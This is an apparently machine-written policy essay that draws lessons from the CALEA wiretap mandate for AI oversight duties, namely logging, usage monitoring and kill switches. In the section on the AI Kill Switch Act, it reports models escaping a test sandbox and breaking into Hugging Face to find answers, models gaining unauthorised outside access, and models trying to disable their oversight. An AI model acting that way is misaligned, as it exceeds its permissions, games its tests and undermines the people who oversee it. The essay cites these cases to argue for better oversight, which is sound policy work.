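# Lessons from wiretap mandates for building oversight mechanisms into AI services

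## What wiretap mandates are and what is proposed for AI

A wiretap mandate is a law that requires telephone and internet carriers to build their networks so that government agencies can listen in when a court or other legal authority allows it. Lawful interception is surveillance that a carrier carries out for an agency on such authority, and the carrier's interception capability is the equipment and software used for it. The American mandate is the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of 1994, or CALEA. A mandate adds a capability but does not authorise any surveillance. A 1968 statute had already given American police the power to tap telephones with a court order. The House Judiciary Committee wrote in its report on the CALEA bill, *Telecommunications Carrier Assistance to the Government* (1994), that the bill "will not expand that authority".

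Lawmakers and researchers now propose similar duties for artificial intelligence. Companies that run AI models would have to keep records of use, watch for dangerous use, or maintain the ability to slow a model down or switch it off. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, is an example of the last. These functions are oversight mechanisms, which the company builds and operates but an outside authority can require or use. Telephone carriers have worked under a similar arrangement for about thirty years, so their record is the obvious place to look for common problems.

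### How a telephone tap worked, and what broke it

For most of the twentieth century, a telephone call was a continuous electrical circuit, with a loop of wire connecting each telephone to a switch. To tap the call, an officer touched a wire from a speaker or recorder to that circuit. People on the line might notice only a slight drop in volume, according to the legal scholar Justin Hurwitz (2017) in *EncryptionCongress mod (Apple + CALEA)*. Officers usually did this at the local exchange, the building where a district's lines met, using a pair of alligator clips, as the security researcher Susan Landau (2024) recalls in *CALEA Was a National Security Disaster Waiting to Happen*. Each telephone number belonged to one line in one place. Until AT&T was broken up in 1984, most of the American network followed its standards, so the same method worked from town to town.

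Officers could collect two sorts of information this way, and the law treats them differently. Content is what people say or write. Metadata is who communicated, when, and with whom, and CALEA's term for it in telephone calls is call-identifying information. A wiretap collects content, while a pen register collects only metadata on outgoing calls, chiefly the numbers dialled, and a trap-and-trace order collects only metadata on incoming ones. As Hurwitz recounts, the US Supreme Court held that the Constitution's protection against unreasonable searches covers the content of a call but not the numbers dialled, and Congress has kept the two separate in its statutes since.

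Call forwarding is the clearest example of how the clips stopped working. A subscriber could have incoming calls sent to another number. *Electronic Surveillance in a Digital Age* (1995), by the Office of Technology Assessment, a research agency of the US Congress, explains that the switch rerouted these calls itself, so the conversations never travelled down the subscriber's own wire. An officer listening on that wire heard none of them. Call transfer caused a related problem, because a subscriber could connect two other people and drop off the line while they went on talking. With speed dialling, the subscriber pressed one or two digits and the switch looked up the rest, so the digits on the wire no longer revealed whom the subscriber was calling. This could end a tap altogether, because officers had to stop listening to calls that seemed irrelevant to the investigation, Hurwitz notes,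 and a call to an unknown number could seem irrelevant.

Digital technology, which people often blame, was only partly responsible for these difficulties. Digital transmission lets many calls share one line in interleaved pieces, so isolating one call takes equipment that can sort them. But Hurwitz points out that most calls still travelled in analogue form from the customer's telephone to the first switch, and the old method could reach them there. Routing was the larger problem, because switches now determined where a call went and subscribers could change its destination from their own handsets. According to the committee's report, call forwarding had long existed on analogue networks, too. But the number of people with such features was now growing quickly. Office of Technology Assessment figures show that nearly half of the major telephone companies' switches were digital in 1989 and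 80 per cent were by 1993.

Mobile phones removed the fixed wire. A mobile phone moves from one radio tower to another during a conversation, and only the network's switches keep track of where it is. The United States had more than 16 million cellular subscribers by the mid-1990s, and an agency that wanted to follow one of them needed the carrier's switches to track the phone.

The FBI told Congress of 183 cases in which federal, state or local agencies had run into technical problems. Call forwarding, the standard example, accounted for ten. The largest group, 54 cases, involved the limited number of ports on cellular systems, which capped how many taps could run at once. In another 33, the agency could not capture dialled digits at the same time as the sound. The count came from an informal survey, and the FBI had raised it from 91 after sceptics questioned whether a problem existed. The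 FBI gave Congress the details in confidence, so outsiders could not check them. But the General Accounting Office, which audits for Congress, did its own interviews with telephone companies and switch manufacturers and also found real obstacles, including call forwarding and the limited capacity of cellular systems.

The law at the time did not settle who had to fix this. Since 1970, American courts had been able to order a telephone company to give whatever technical help a tap required, but no court had decided whether the company also had to design its network so that a tap would be possible. The House Judiciary Committee explained that the question had never come up because there had been a wire to clip on to. CALEA extended the company's duty to cooperate to include designing its network for tapping. The AI proposals would also impose design duties, which would affect how a company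 builds its service long before it receives an order.

### Where an AI request goes

Suppose a tenant asks a letting agency's chatbot whether the landlord may keep the deposit. The chatbot is an application, and the agency probably did not make the model behind it. The application puts together a prompt, the full text that the model will receive, from the agency's standing instructions, the tenant's question, and perhaps the lease from the agency's files and the results of a search. It sends the prompt to a model provider, a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic that offers a model to users. The model then performs inference, the work of answering requests, as distinct from training, which produced the model. The computation runs on chips in a data centre that may belong to another firm, a compute provider such as Amazon Web Services. The answer comes back by the same path. *From Models to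 Services* (2026), a survey of security in hosted AI, adds that an application may also run in a loop, in which the model's output sets off further searches or actions and their results go back to the model.

Each of these layers offers a different view of the request and a different way to stop it.

The letting agency knows the most about the tenant. It has the tenant's name, lease and question, as well as the chatbot's answer, and it can refuse the request, close the tenant's account or disconnect a tool that the chatbot was using. It knows little about what happens upstream, and can tell which model answered only through the provider's interface. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025), a study of who does what in the AI industry, also found that downstream users often can see little of what happens upstream.

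The model provider receives the whole prompt, including the lease, and produces the reply. It knows the letting agency as a customer but may know of the tenant only from the prompt. It can block a single request, slow or suspend the agency's account, or withdraw the model from everyone who uses it. No other layer can both see the content and control a particular model, so the model provider is a natural place for an oversight mechanism, but it is also where such a mechanism would intrude most. Samar Ansari (2026) notes in *Beyond Training*, a classification of ways to govern AI at the inference stage, that monitoring each query directly affects users' privacy in a way that monitoring a training run does not.

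A compute provider sees less. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) examines what such a firm could learn without reading its customers' data. Heim and colleagues judge that billing information and basic measurements of hardware use would probably show whether a customer is training a model or running one, and how much computing the job has consumed. Without access to the customer's code and data, the provider could not tell what data went into the training or whether the customer had run a particular safety test. These are judgements about feasibility, and the paper lists resistance to deliberate evasion among the unsolved problems. If the compute provider cuts off a model provider, every application that relies on those machines may fail, including the letting agency's chatbot. Confidential computing, a form of hardware isolation that keeps data unreadable to the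 compute provider even during processing, further limits what it can see. Heim and colleagues think this technology could also help oversight, because with more research it might let customers prove facts about their work without showing the data.

The chip, at the lowest layer of an AI service, carries out operations without tracking which customers are renting it or on what terms. The software that serves a model runs requests from several customers together on shared chips, so a control that halted a chip over one concerning request would also halt other customers' requests.

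Other authors divide the industry differently. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026), for instance, separates infrastructure, models and platforms. But a statute binds companies, so its drafter needs to know which company operates each part, and one company may operate more than one of the four. Google makes models and also runs a cloud business, so a duty on compute providers that covered only their customers' use would miss Google's own. Some developers publish their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone with a copy can run the model. Someone who does so on a home computer fills the roles of application, model provider and compute provider, which leaves no company able to log or refuse requests.

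### Three kinds of oversight mechanism

Logging means keeping a record of what an AI system did. If a tenant complains that an agency's chatbot misquoted the lease, the agency can check the stored conversation. A log may hold content (the prompts and replies) or only metadata, such as which account used which model and when.

Usage monitoring means checking how a service is used for signs of trouble, either during use or soon after. For example, a model provider's software flags an account that requested four thousand near-identical messages about undelivered parcels overnight, and refers it to an employee, who suspects fraud.

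Shutdown covers every way of stopping or limiting a service. For example, a shop might take its chatbot offline after the chatbot starts promising customers goods at a tenth of the price. Milder forms include suspending one account, disabling one function, and throttling (slowing the rate at which a model answers).

AI companies already have much of this for their own purposes. Ansari lists twenty mechanisms for governing AI at the inference stage and finds that a major provider already runs some commercial version of fifteen of them. The ratings cover only whether the technology exists. They assume a cooperative company and users of low to moderate skill, and Ansari finds no mechanism adequate when a highly capable state runs the model. The ratings are also largely one person's judgement, though a second rater checked seven of the twenty and agreed exactly on five. Even with these limits,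 the starting point differs from that of 1994, when carriers had to add interception functions to switches that lacked them. A law on AI would more often take a function that a company already runs at its own discretion and set what it must do, how reliable it must be and who outside the company may use it.

| Oversight mechanism | Nearest telecom counterpart | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Logging | Laws that make carriers keep records of customers' activity for a set time | An AI log may need to hold content to be of any use |
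| Usage monitoring | Lawful interception: wiretaps for content, pen registers for metadata | Interception follows a known target; monitoring looks for one |
| Shutdown | No close counterpart | Interception leaves the service running |

The comparison fits logging fairly well, and Heim and colleagues cite telecom record-keeping laws as a precedent for giving compute providers a similar role.

Usage monitoring resembles wiretapping less than it seems to. A wiretap targets a person identified in a court order, and CALEA requires the carrier to isolate that person's communications "to the exclusion of any other communications". Usage monitoring has no suspect at the start, so it has to scan everyone's requests to find the few that matter. The central safeguard in wiretap law, a judge's decision about a particular target, therefore cannot apply until the monitoring has already taken place.

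Shutting down an AI model has no close counterpart in wiretap mandates. The four capabilities that CALEA requires all serve to get information to an agency quietly, and none cuts off service. Carriers must even carry out interceptions with "a minimum of interference" with the subscriber's service. They can disconnect customers, but CALEA doesn't require them to be ready to do so on a government's order. The risks differ as a result, because a wrongful tap can go unnoticed for years when taps are designed to be secret, whereas everyone who depends on a model notices within minutes that it has stopped, and by then the harm has begun. Telecom experience therefore offers many lessons about who should hold the power to shut down a model and how to guard that power, but few about when to use it.

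### The decisions a drafter faces

Kevin Frazier (2026) argues in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that proposals for AI kill switches leave open who would decide on a shutdown, how much would be shut down, and what would justify it. Logging and monitoring duties raise the same questions and a few more. These questions are easier to answer in order because each answer limits the next. For example, a system that stores everyone's prompts needs heavier protection than one that only counts requests.

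1. Should the law require a capability at all? The case depends on what companies already do without a mandate and on what an authority cannot learn or stop today.
2. What must the capability do, and at which layer? "Keep logs" could mean a letting agency's conversations or a data centre's billing records.
3. Who may use it? A company's own staff, a regulator, a minister and a judge are all possible, alone or in combination, and the law has to set the grounds on which they may act.
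4. How far does it reach? The drafter has to choose the companies, models and uses that the duty covers, and decide how anyone could extend it later.
5. How will the company protect it from intruders? In 2024 hackers whom investigators linked to the Chinese government, a group known as Salt Typhoon, broke into American carriers and may have reached the very systems that handle wiretap requests.
6. How will the company record its use? An activation record is a log entry showing that someone used the capability, who it was, on what authority and against which target. Without one, a misuse looks the same as an ordinary day.
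7. Who pays for it, who tests that it works and is secure, and who enforces the duty when a company falls short?

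## How the wiretap duty was written and built into telephone networks

### From the FBI's proposal to the 1994 Act

The FBI drafted the first version of the wiretap duty, and no one in Congress would sponsor it. In March 1992 the Justice Department was circulating a proposal to keep telephone networks tappable at customers' expense, according to an Associated Press story that the hacker magazine Phrack reprinted in *The Digital Telephony Proposal* (1992). In May the FBI (1992) put out a revised bill with six requirements. A company would have to let the government intercept a suspect's communications as they happened, separated from everyone else's, even if the suspect moved or forwarded calls. It would also have to deliver the communications to a government site off its premises, without the suspect noticing and without harming anyone's service. The bill covered every provider of electronic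 communications and every private branch exchange, a switchboard that an organization such as an office or hospital runs for itself. Violations would cost up to $10,000 a day.

These requirements are close to the ones Congress enacted two years later. The main difference was who would decide what they meant. An earlier draft had let the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the telecommunications regulator, set technical standards. The May version removed that role and left the Attorney General in sole charge, as Banisar (1992) noted in *May '92 Version of FBI Digital Telephony Proposal*. Only the Attorney General could exempt whole classes of company, grant individual waivers and take violators to court. A company unsure whether a new switch complied would have had to ask the same official who could take it to court. Landau (2005), in *Security, Wiretapping, and the Internet*, wrote that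 the proposal "put government in the middle of telephone-equipment design", under an official with no reputation for technical expertise. Industry and civil-liberties groups both opposed it.

The proposal came back in early 1994 with the Clinton administration's support, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, warned its members about it (EFF, 1994). It gained support once FBI director Louis Freeh began lobbying for it in person, according to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Ethics and the Law on the Electronic Frontier* (2005). Senator Patrick Leahy and Representative Don Edwards then rewrote it.

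Edwards explained the reasoning in a memo that EFF (1994) circulated. For more than a year, telephone companies and equipment makers had been meeting with the FBI to plan tappable systems. The meetings were closed, attendees had to sign non-disclosure agreements, and privacy was not part of the committee's job. The telephone companies cited this cooperation as proof that no law was necessary. Edwards argued that future networks would accommodate wiretaps whether or not Congress acted, so Congress should limit what the agencies could ask for, make the standards public and let outsiders challenge them.

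That argument won over some critics. At a hearing in September 1994, two industry associations and EFF still doubted that the FBI had proved its case, but agreed that the new bill was much better. EFF's summary of the hearing (1994) lists the bar on government design authority among the improvements. In August, EFF had said that it did not support the concept but preferred this version if Congress was going to pass a bill. The American Civil Liberties Union and other groups condemned the bill, which became law on 25 October 1994.

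| | FBI proposal, May 1992 | CALEA, 1994 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | All providers of electronic communications, and operators of private switchboards | Telephone and mobile carriers, but not information services or private networks |
| Who settles the technical details | The Attorney General, through exemptions, waivers and lawsuits | Industry standards bodies, with review by the FCC |
| A service that a company cannot reasonably make tappable | Unlawful without a waiver | Lawful |
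| Time to comply | 18 months for the public network, three years for others | Four years, with extensions of up to two |
| How outsiders can object | No procedure | Anyone may petition the FCC |

The police agencies got the design duty they had wanted since 1992. The carriers got more time, a leading role in writing the standards and a promise of federal money for altering older equipment, but not the broader scope they wanted. Roy Neel, who spoke for the telephone companies, wanted the duty to cover all telecommunications networks and warned that anything less might create "safe harbors for criminals", according to an account of the August hearing posted to the Interesting People mailing list. Freeh accepted the narrower scope but expected Congress to reconsider it if problems arose.

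The House Judiciary Committee's report listed several protections that privacy advocates gained, which had little to do with telephone switches. Investigators would need a court order, rather than just a subpoena, to find out whom a person had been emailing. They could not use a pen register to track a person's location. The law against eavesdropping would also cover cordless phones. A drafter who needs support for an AI oversight duty could make a similar trade by tightening the rules on access to existing records in the same bill that requires new ones.

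### What the statute requires

Four capabilities form the core of CALEA, and the U.S. Code's *Assistance capability requirements* sets them out. A carrier must be able to do the following when an agency has a court order or other lawful authority:

1. Isolate one subscriber's communications. The carrier has to pick out everything that travels to or from that subscriber, normally as it happens, and leave out everyone else's. A separate wire to each telephone used to do this automatically.
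2. Isolate call-identifying information. That is the call's metadata, and the duty covers only what is "reasonably available". The FCC's *Additional assistance capability requirements for wireline, cellular, and PCS telecommunications carriers* (2021) explains that information meets this test if it is present at an interception point and the carrier can supply it without unduly burdensome changes to the network.
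3. Deliver both to the agency. The format has to let the agency carry the material over its own lines to a place away from the carrier's premises.
4. Do all of this unobtrusively. The carrier has to keep the interception secret and disturb service as little as possible. It must also protect the communications that the agency has no authority to intercept.

The statute requires these results but leaves the method to the carrier. It also forbids law enforcement agencies from requiring or prohibiting "any specific design of equipment, facilities, services, features, or system configurations". The House Judiciary Committee called its approach the exact opposite of the original proposals, which would have kept services that could not be tapped off the market. Under CALEA, a carrier may offer such a service if compliance is not reasonably achievable.

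The duty is so general that a carrier can't be sure it has done enough. CALEA therefore provides a safe harbour, which treats a carrier as compliant if it follows a published standard from an industry body. This rule is in the part of the U.S. Code that opens with *Cooperation of equipment manufacturers and providers of telecommunications support services*. A carrier may use another method, but then lacks that protection. The duty applies even if no standard exists. Anyone who thinks a standard is deficient can ask the FCC to write a better one, and the FCC must then consider cost, the privacy of people who are not targets, and the effect on new technology.

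Carriers buy their switches from manufacturers and cannot easily add functions themselves, so manufacturers must supply the necessary features within a reasonable time and at a reasonable price. The Attorney General must also publish estimates of how many interceptions agencies will run at once, a requirement that responds to the shortage of ports on cellular systems.

CALEA exempts "information services". The U.S. Code's *Interception of Digital and Other Communications* defines them as services for generating, storing, processing or retrieving information over a telecommunications network, and includes electronic messaging. The exemption depends on the activity, so one company can be inside the law for one service and outside it for another. The House Judiciary Committee gave voicemail as an example: CALEA covers the redirection of a call to the voice mailbox but not the storage of the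 message there. The exemption also has a limited effect. An email provider still had to help carry out a wiretap order, but did not have to design its system in advance to make the tap possible. An AI statute could separate these duties in the same way, and ask small companies to assist with an order without asking them to build anything. (In 2005 the FCC extended CALEA to broadband access and some internet telephony.)

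Under CALEA, a carrier must decrypt a communication only if it provided the encryption and holds the information needed to undo it. If a customer encrypts calls with their own software, the carrier gives them to the authority still encrypted. A carrier may also sell encryption without keeping a key, and the House Judiciary Committee stated that nothing in the bill prevented this. According to Hurwitz, the government believed at the time that its own standardised encryption system had dealt with the immediate problem, so it dropped its attempts to regulate encryption through CALEA. A compute provider that offers confidential computing is in much the same position as a carrier that sells encryption and keeps no key. If an AI statute copied CALEA's rule, that provider would have to give an authority only the data it could read.

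### How the standards divided the work

The American industry standard is J-STD-025, and the FCC's rules name it as one way to comply. ANSI's *Lawfully Authorized Electronic Surveillance* (2003), a catalogue entry for one edition, says the standard covers the interfaces between a carrier and a law enforcement agency. The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) publishes equivalent standards, and Landau reports that it modelled its interception interface on CALEA's requirements. The American and European standards use different terms, but their parts match closely enough that 3GPP, which writes mobile network standards, has published a table of equivalent terms.

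Four parts do the work:

- The administration function is the carrier's control desk. It holds the details of each order and tells the other parts what to intercept and when to stop.
- The interception point is the place in the network, usually a switch, where the carrier copies the target's communications.
- The mediation function collects the copies, puts them into the standard format and sends them to the right agency. J-STD-025 calls it the delivery function.
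- The collection function is the agency's own equipment, which receives and records the material.

The latest architecture from 3GPP (2025) still uses the same division, with an administration function, points of interception, and a mediation and delivery function. A police force does not need different equipment for every make of switch because the mediation function converts each switch's output into the agreed format. Manufacturers can therefore change their switches without affecting the agency.

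ETSI's design has three handover interfaces between carrier and agency: HI1 carries administrative messages about an order, HI2 carries metadata and HI3 carries content. J-STD-025 likewise has one channel for call data and another for call content. The separation serves a legal purpose, because an agency with only a pen register order may receive metadata but not conversations, and the carrier can leave the content channel off.

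Separating content from metadata is harder than the diagram suggests. Landau points to digits that a caller presses after a call has connected. A caller might be entering a prescription number at a pharmacy, which is content, or giving a long-distance service the number to call, which is metadata. Both travel on the content channel. Internet-style networks have a similar difficulty because each packet carries both address information and part of the message. The FCC decided in 1999 that carriers could hand over such packets even when an agency had no authority to intercept the content, according to *CALEA Background* (2010) from the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT). CDT is a civil-liberties group that fought the decision in court, so its account is partisan.

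The same proceeding shows how much the statute had left open. The House Judiciary Committee had meant the four capabilities as "both a floor and a ceiling", and Freeh had testified that the FBI wanted no more access than it had before. But when the industry produced its standard, the FBI petitioned the FCC to add to it and CDT petitioned to cut it back. In August 1999 the FCC sided largely with the FBI. It required six additional capabilities and made wireless companies provide callers' locations. The industry then revised its standard as *J-STD-025A*. Carriers and privacy groups appealed, and a court returned part of the decision to the FCC. The general deadline had already moved from October 1998 to June 2000, and the FCC responded to the court with further technical requirements due by June 2002, nearly eight years after the Act passed.

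### One court order, step by step

Suppose federal agents believe that a drug dealer is arranging deliveries by mobile phone and want to listen to the calls. The details vary between carriers, but a wiretap order follows roughly this path.

1. Agents and prosecutors prepare the application. The agents write an affidavit, the Justice Department's Criminal Division approves the request, and a federal prosecutor takes it to a judge. The judge signs the order, and the court keeps the papers under seal.
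2. The agency sends the order to the carrier. A carrier employee checks it and enters the dealer's number, the type of surveillance, the end date and the agency's delivery address into the administration function. (CALEA requires a carrier employee to take part in activating an interception at a switch.) The carrier now has a record that the dealer is a target.
3. The administration function sends instructions to the interception points and the mediation function. In a mobile network, the carrier's central subscriber database, the Home Location Register, also contains the dealer's wiretap status, according to Landau.
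4. A supplier calls the dealer, who has forwarded all calls to a cousin's flat. The switch redirects the call as usual and copies it. Forwarding no longer defeats the tap, because the interception point is in the switch that redirects the call.
5. The mediation function labels the copies with a case number and sends them out on separate channels. The metadata must reach the agency within eight seconds at least 95 per cent of the time, under an FCC rule that FindLaw reproduces. The rule also requires time stamps accurate to 200 milliseconds, so that officers can match the numbers to the conversation. CALEA does not require the carrier to keep a copy.
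6. The agency's collection equipment records the call. Officers listen, and stop if the conversation has nothing to do with the investigation. The recording stays with the agency.
7. The dealer drives into an area that another carrier serves. The first carrier must make sure the agency can find out which company has taken over. Landau explains that the second carrier checks the dealer's entry in the Home Location Register, learns of the order and starts its own interception.
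8. The order expires. The carrier turns off the interception, and the agency keeps its recordings for the case.

The process leaves the agency with the conversations and the carrier with a list of the people under surveillance. That list is sensitive even without the recordings, because a foreign intelligence service could use it to learn which of its agents the government had discovered.

With a pen register order, the path would be the same except that the agency would get only the metadata. An AI provider required to produce one customer's records could divide the work similarly, with one system holding the authorisation, another extracting the records and a third formatting and sending them. But prompts do not arrive with the metadata on a separate channel, and a name or address may appear anywhere in the text, so the drafter would have to define which fields count as metadata.

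### What changed after the system was built

The statute's requirements have stayed much the same while the networks have changed, as the computer scientist Matt Blaze told Congress in 2025 in testimony that Schneier quotes in *Arguing Against CALEA* (2025). Blaze argued that illegally intercepting communications had become much like any other computer break-in. Landau identifies four changes that appear to have made break-ins easier, and stresses "appears" because the carriers have released no technical details.

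In 1992 the FBI described a simple arrangement for delivering intercepted communications, in which the government leased a line from the carrier's switch to its own building. Later rules allowed carriers to send both content and metadata over the internet. This avoids needing a dedicated line for every tap, but Landau considers leased lines much easier to secure.

Automation replaced much of the manual work of wiretapping. Blaze told the committee that setting up a wiretap no longer required a person at the telephone company, The Washington Times (2025) reported. An intruder who once needed an insider's help may now need only access to a computer. CALEA's rule about employees still applies, but an employee's part can now involve only a few keystrokes.

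Carriers also concentrated information about targets in fewer places. In the 1980s, telephone companies kept wiretap records at local work centres, a few to each city. A Home Location Register covers hundreds of thousands of subscribers, so one intrusion there can reveal far more. Draft security tests from 3GPP (2026) list target identifiers and access credentials among the assets that need protection.

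Finally, outside firms took over some of the work. Interception is complicated, and a small carrier may receive few orders. The FCC's broadband decision (Federal Register, 2006) discussed complying either by following an industry standard or by hiring a "trusted third party". These firms can deliver intercepted communications to agencies on behalf of many carriers. Landau suggests that the 2024 break-ins might have started at one of them, but offers no direct evidence.

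None of these changes required Congress to amend the four capabilities. Sending a call over the internet counts as delivering it, just as using a leased line did. CALEA could therefore still apply when technology changed, but its wording also gave nobody a reason to reconsider the risks. An AI statute could avoid this by requiring a new security review whenever a company changes how it stores records, how it activates the capability or how it sends data to an authority.

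### Should a statute state a result or prescribe a design?

The FBI's bill of May 1992 failed and CALEA succeeded, although the bill, like CALEA, mostly specified results rather than a design. The bill still amounted to government control over design because the same official would interpret the requirements, grant the exceptions and seek the fines. Besides wording the required results carefully, a statute has to settle who turns them into technical detail and how anyone else can object.

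Lawmakers had good reason to leave the detail out in 1994. Nobody knew it yet, so prescribing a design would have meant guessing. The Congressional Budget Office could not estimate later costs with confidence because the technical solutions were still unknown. Two years earlier, congressional auditors had found that the FBI had not adequately defined its requirements. AI services change quickly too, and a law that specified today's method of storing prompts could easily be out of date before it took effect.

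A duty that specifies a result can still rest on assumptions about technology. CALEA refers to subscribers, carriers and service areas, and Hurwitz notes that Congress wrote it for a network of centralised switches. A similar AI duty might assume that every request has an account holder and passes through a model provider, neither of which is true when someone runs a model at home.

Mandates also need to state the required results precisely. CALEA required carriers to protect the privacy and security of communications not covered by an order. Yet according to Landau, J-STD-025A did not require authentication (a check on who is connecting) for access to either delivery channel. The companies and agencies working on the standard had stronger reasons to make delivery work than to make it secure. The eight-second rule is a better model because an inspector can measure compliance with it.

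Detailed rules make more sense at the point where a company hands material to an authority. An agency that deals with hundreds of carriers benefits from a common format, and J-STD-025 concentrates on the connection between carrier and agency. For an AI logging duty, a statute might require a model provider to produce the records of one named account, and no others, within 24 hours. A standard could then set the file format and the method of checking the requester's identity, while the provider chose its own database. A law that required every provider to keep all prompts in a system that a regulator could search would dictate far more than the regulator needs and create a much larger collection to protect.

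The drafter then has to choose who writes the standard. Congress could rely on the telephone industry because the industry already had standards bodies and a committee that met with the FBI. The FCC was mostly reactive. In 2006 it decided that intervening in the broadband standards would be premature unless someone filed a petition. That approach leaves outsiders to find flaws in a standard and pay to challenge it. An AI statute could set a date by which the regulator must write the standard if industry has not, require a public draft, and give privacy and security specialists a seat on the body that writes it.

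## Whether to require a capability at all

The question of who writes a standard arises only if the law requires a capability. In 1994 the FBI wanted a requirement because police were losing a wiretapping power they had held since 1968. The sponsors of the AI Kill Switch Act worry instead that AI companies may be able to stop their models today, but no law requires them to keep that ability. Opponents of both have raised much the same objection, that a capability built for the authorities will eventually be used by someone else.

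### The police case

FBI director Louis Freeh told a Senate hearing in March 1994 that "we could be out of the wiretap business in a very short time", according to a Reuters story that Ferguson (1994) reposted to a mailing list. He said that agencies had abandoned 91 court-approved wiretaps the year before, which was the FBI's first count of the problem. Freeh called wiretaps "crucial to the fight against drugs, terrorism, kidnapping and sophisticated white-collar crime" in 1995 testimony, which appears in *Efforts to Ban Encryption* by the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a research group that opposed CALEA. Some technologists agreed with Freeh. In a special issue of PRIVACY Forum (1994), the computer scientist Dorothy Denning urged readers to support the CALEA bill because new technology was threatening court-ordered wiretaps.

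The best argument for CALEA is that it "merely maintains the status quo", as Freeh (1995) wrote in a letter after it passed. A judge who approves a wiretap has already weighed the target's privacy against the needs of the investigation, and a carrier that redesigns its network can undo that decision without meaning to.

*Keys Under Doormats* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2015) quotes a later FBI director, James Comey, as wanting to use "the front door, with clarity and transparency". He accepted that attackers would exploit any weakness, and concluded that engineers should plan for interception "during the design phase" rather than improvise it when an order arrives.

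The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Wiretap Report 2025* lists 1,735 wiretap orders for that year, 24 per cent fewer than in 2024 and 58 per cent fewer than the 4,148 in 2015. Drug cases account for almost all of the ten-year fall, from 3,292 orders to 887, while orders for other crimes stayed at around 850. The 2025 wiretaps had led to 5,633 arrests and 503 convictions by the end of the year. Convictions often come later, and prosecutors reported 1,217 new ones from earlier years' wiretaps. The average wiretap cost $92,963.

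In 94 per cent of the 2025 orders, the judge specified no location for the tap, and most of those taps were on mobile phones. This directly supports CALEA, because alligator clips at a local exchange would be useless in such cases. But we cannot tell from the figures how many of the arrests police would have made anyway. Encryption also limits what CALEA can do. Officers encountered it in 525 wiretaps and could not read the messages in 486 of them.

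The FBI's forecasts have a poor record. In 1992 its Advanced Telephony Unit predicted that within three years no more than 40 per cent of wiretaps would be intelligible, and possibly none, according to Abelson and colleagues. That did not happen. CALEA explains little of this, because the forecast period ended in 1995 and carriers did not have to comply until 1998 at the earliest. The General Accounting Office did find real obstacles, so the FBI was right that a problem existed but overestimated its size. A drafter who hears a similar warning about AI should ask for cases in which an authority has already failed to learn or stop something.

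### The case for a mandatory off switch

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July 2026. It would make developers of the most powerful AI systems keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut them down, and let the Secretary of Homeland Security order developers to use it. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) quotes supporters who argue that this ability should not be left up to companies. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI notes that "no law guarantees" that a company can shut down a malfunctioning system. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation says that advanced models "should never be deployed without a reliable off switch". Hamza Chaudhry, another endorser, cites the scale of the possible harm, including AI-run cyberattacks and help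 with chemical and biological weapons, and tests in which models tried to disable their own oversight.

Competition is another reason to doubt that companies will restrain themselves. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues argue in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) that pressure to keep up with rivals may lead a company to release a model before properly assessing the risks. Some people in the industry seem to share this concern. More than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Meta and other companies asked the federal government to help build tools to "deliberately pace" AI development, according to *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026).

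The sponsors' main evidence comes from the summer of 2026. OpenAI was testing models in a sandbox, a sealed environment meant to keep them off the open internet. The models escaped and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers, to find the answers to the test. Lieu (2026) writes in *AI is already too powerful. We need a kill switch*, "It was just trying to finish its homework," and finds the lack of malice more worrying than malice would be. Anthropic then reviewed its own tests and found three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to outside companies.

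Lieu also answers the objection that the government already has enough power. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department used export-control law to order Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models. *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), summarising an article by the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein, recounts that the order shut the models down worldwide because Anthropic could not check its users' nationality at scale. Lieu complains that officials had no defined risk thresholds and no options between doing nothing and a global shutdown, and argues that an emergency is the wrong time to invent procedures.

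These two pieces of evidence support different duties. The Hugging Face incident was mainly a failure to notice. The models were loose for four days, and the ability to shut them down is of no use until somebody knows it is needed, which is an argument for monitoring. The June order shows that the company could stop its models and that the government could make it do so. But there were no set rules about when and how far the government could use that power, which is a good reason to legislate but a weak reason to require new technology. Representative Don Edwards had supported CALEA for much the same reason.

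Lieu compares the bill to product recalls and to the off switches on subways and jet skis. Each comparison fits only one half of the bill. The rider controls a jet ski's switch, and a regulator can recall contaminated food without any device built into the product. Neither is much of a precedent for an official order that could stop a service that thousands of other businesses depend on.

### The 1997 filing and the problem of incentives

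In December 1997, three civil-liberties groups, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), EPIC and EFF, asked the FCC to move the deadline for carriers to comply with CALEA from October 1998 to October 2000. Susan Landau now cites their filing, *Reply Comments*, as an early security warning. By her account, the groups objected to implementing CALEA before "industry security procedures are determined".

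The groups did write those words in the filing, but to argue that the FCC should first decide which surveillance features the FBI was entitled to, and only then let carriers implement the law and settle their security procedures. Their main complaint was that the FBI was asking for too much. Its latest estimate called for capacity for 57,749 simultaneous interceptions, with no breakdown of how many would collect content and how many only metadata. When the industry voted on its draft standard, 28 police agencies submitted the same 74 pages of objections. The groups concluded that neither carriers nor the public could tell what the law would require. Drafters of an AI mandate could avoid this problem by starting the compliance period only after the authority has published its requirements.

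CDT (2009) recalls arguing at the time that the FCC had overlooked the security risks of running surveillance through networked, computerised switches. The FCC then acted on part of the problem. Its *Implementation of the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act* (1999) required each carrier to put a senior employee in charge of interception security, make sure that its staff knew of and took part in every interception, and document each one. Landau's verdict that security procedures did not come first is therefore too strong. But these rules mostly guard against careless or unlawful taps by people inside the company. When Landau asked FCC staff in 2011 whether they had ever required threat modelling, a systematic study of how an attacker might get in, the eventual answer was "Oh my God, we never thought about this."

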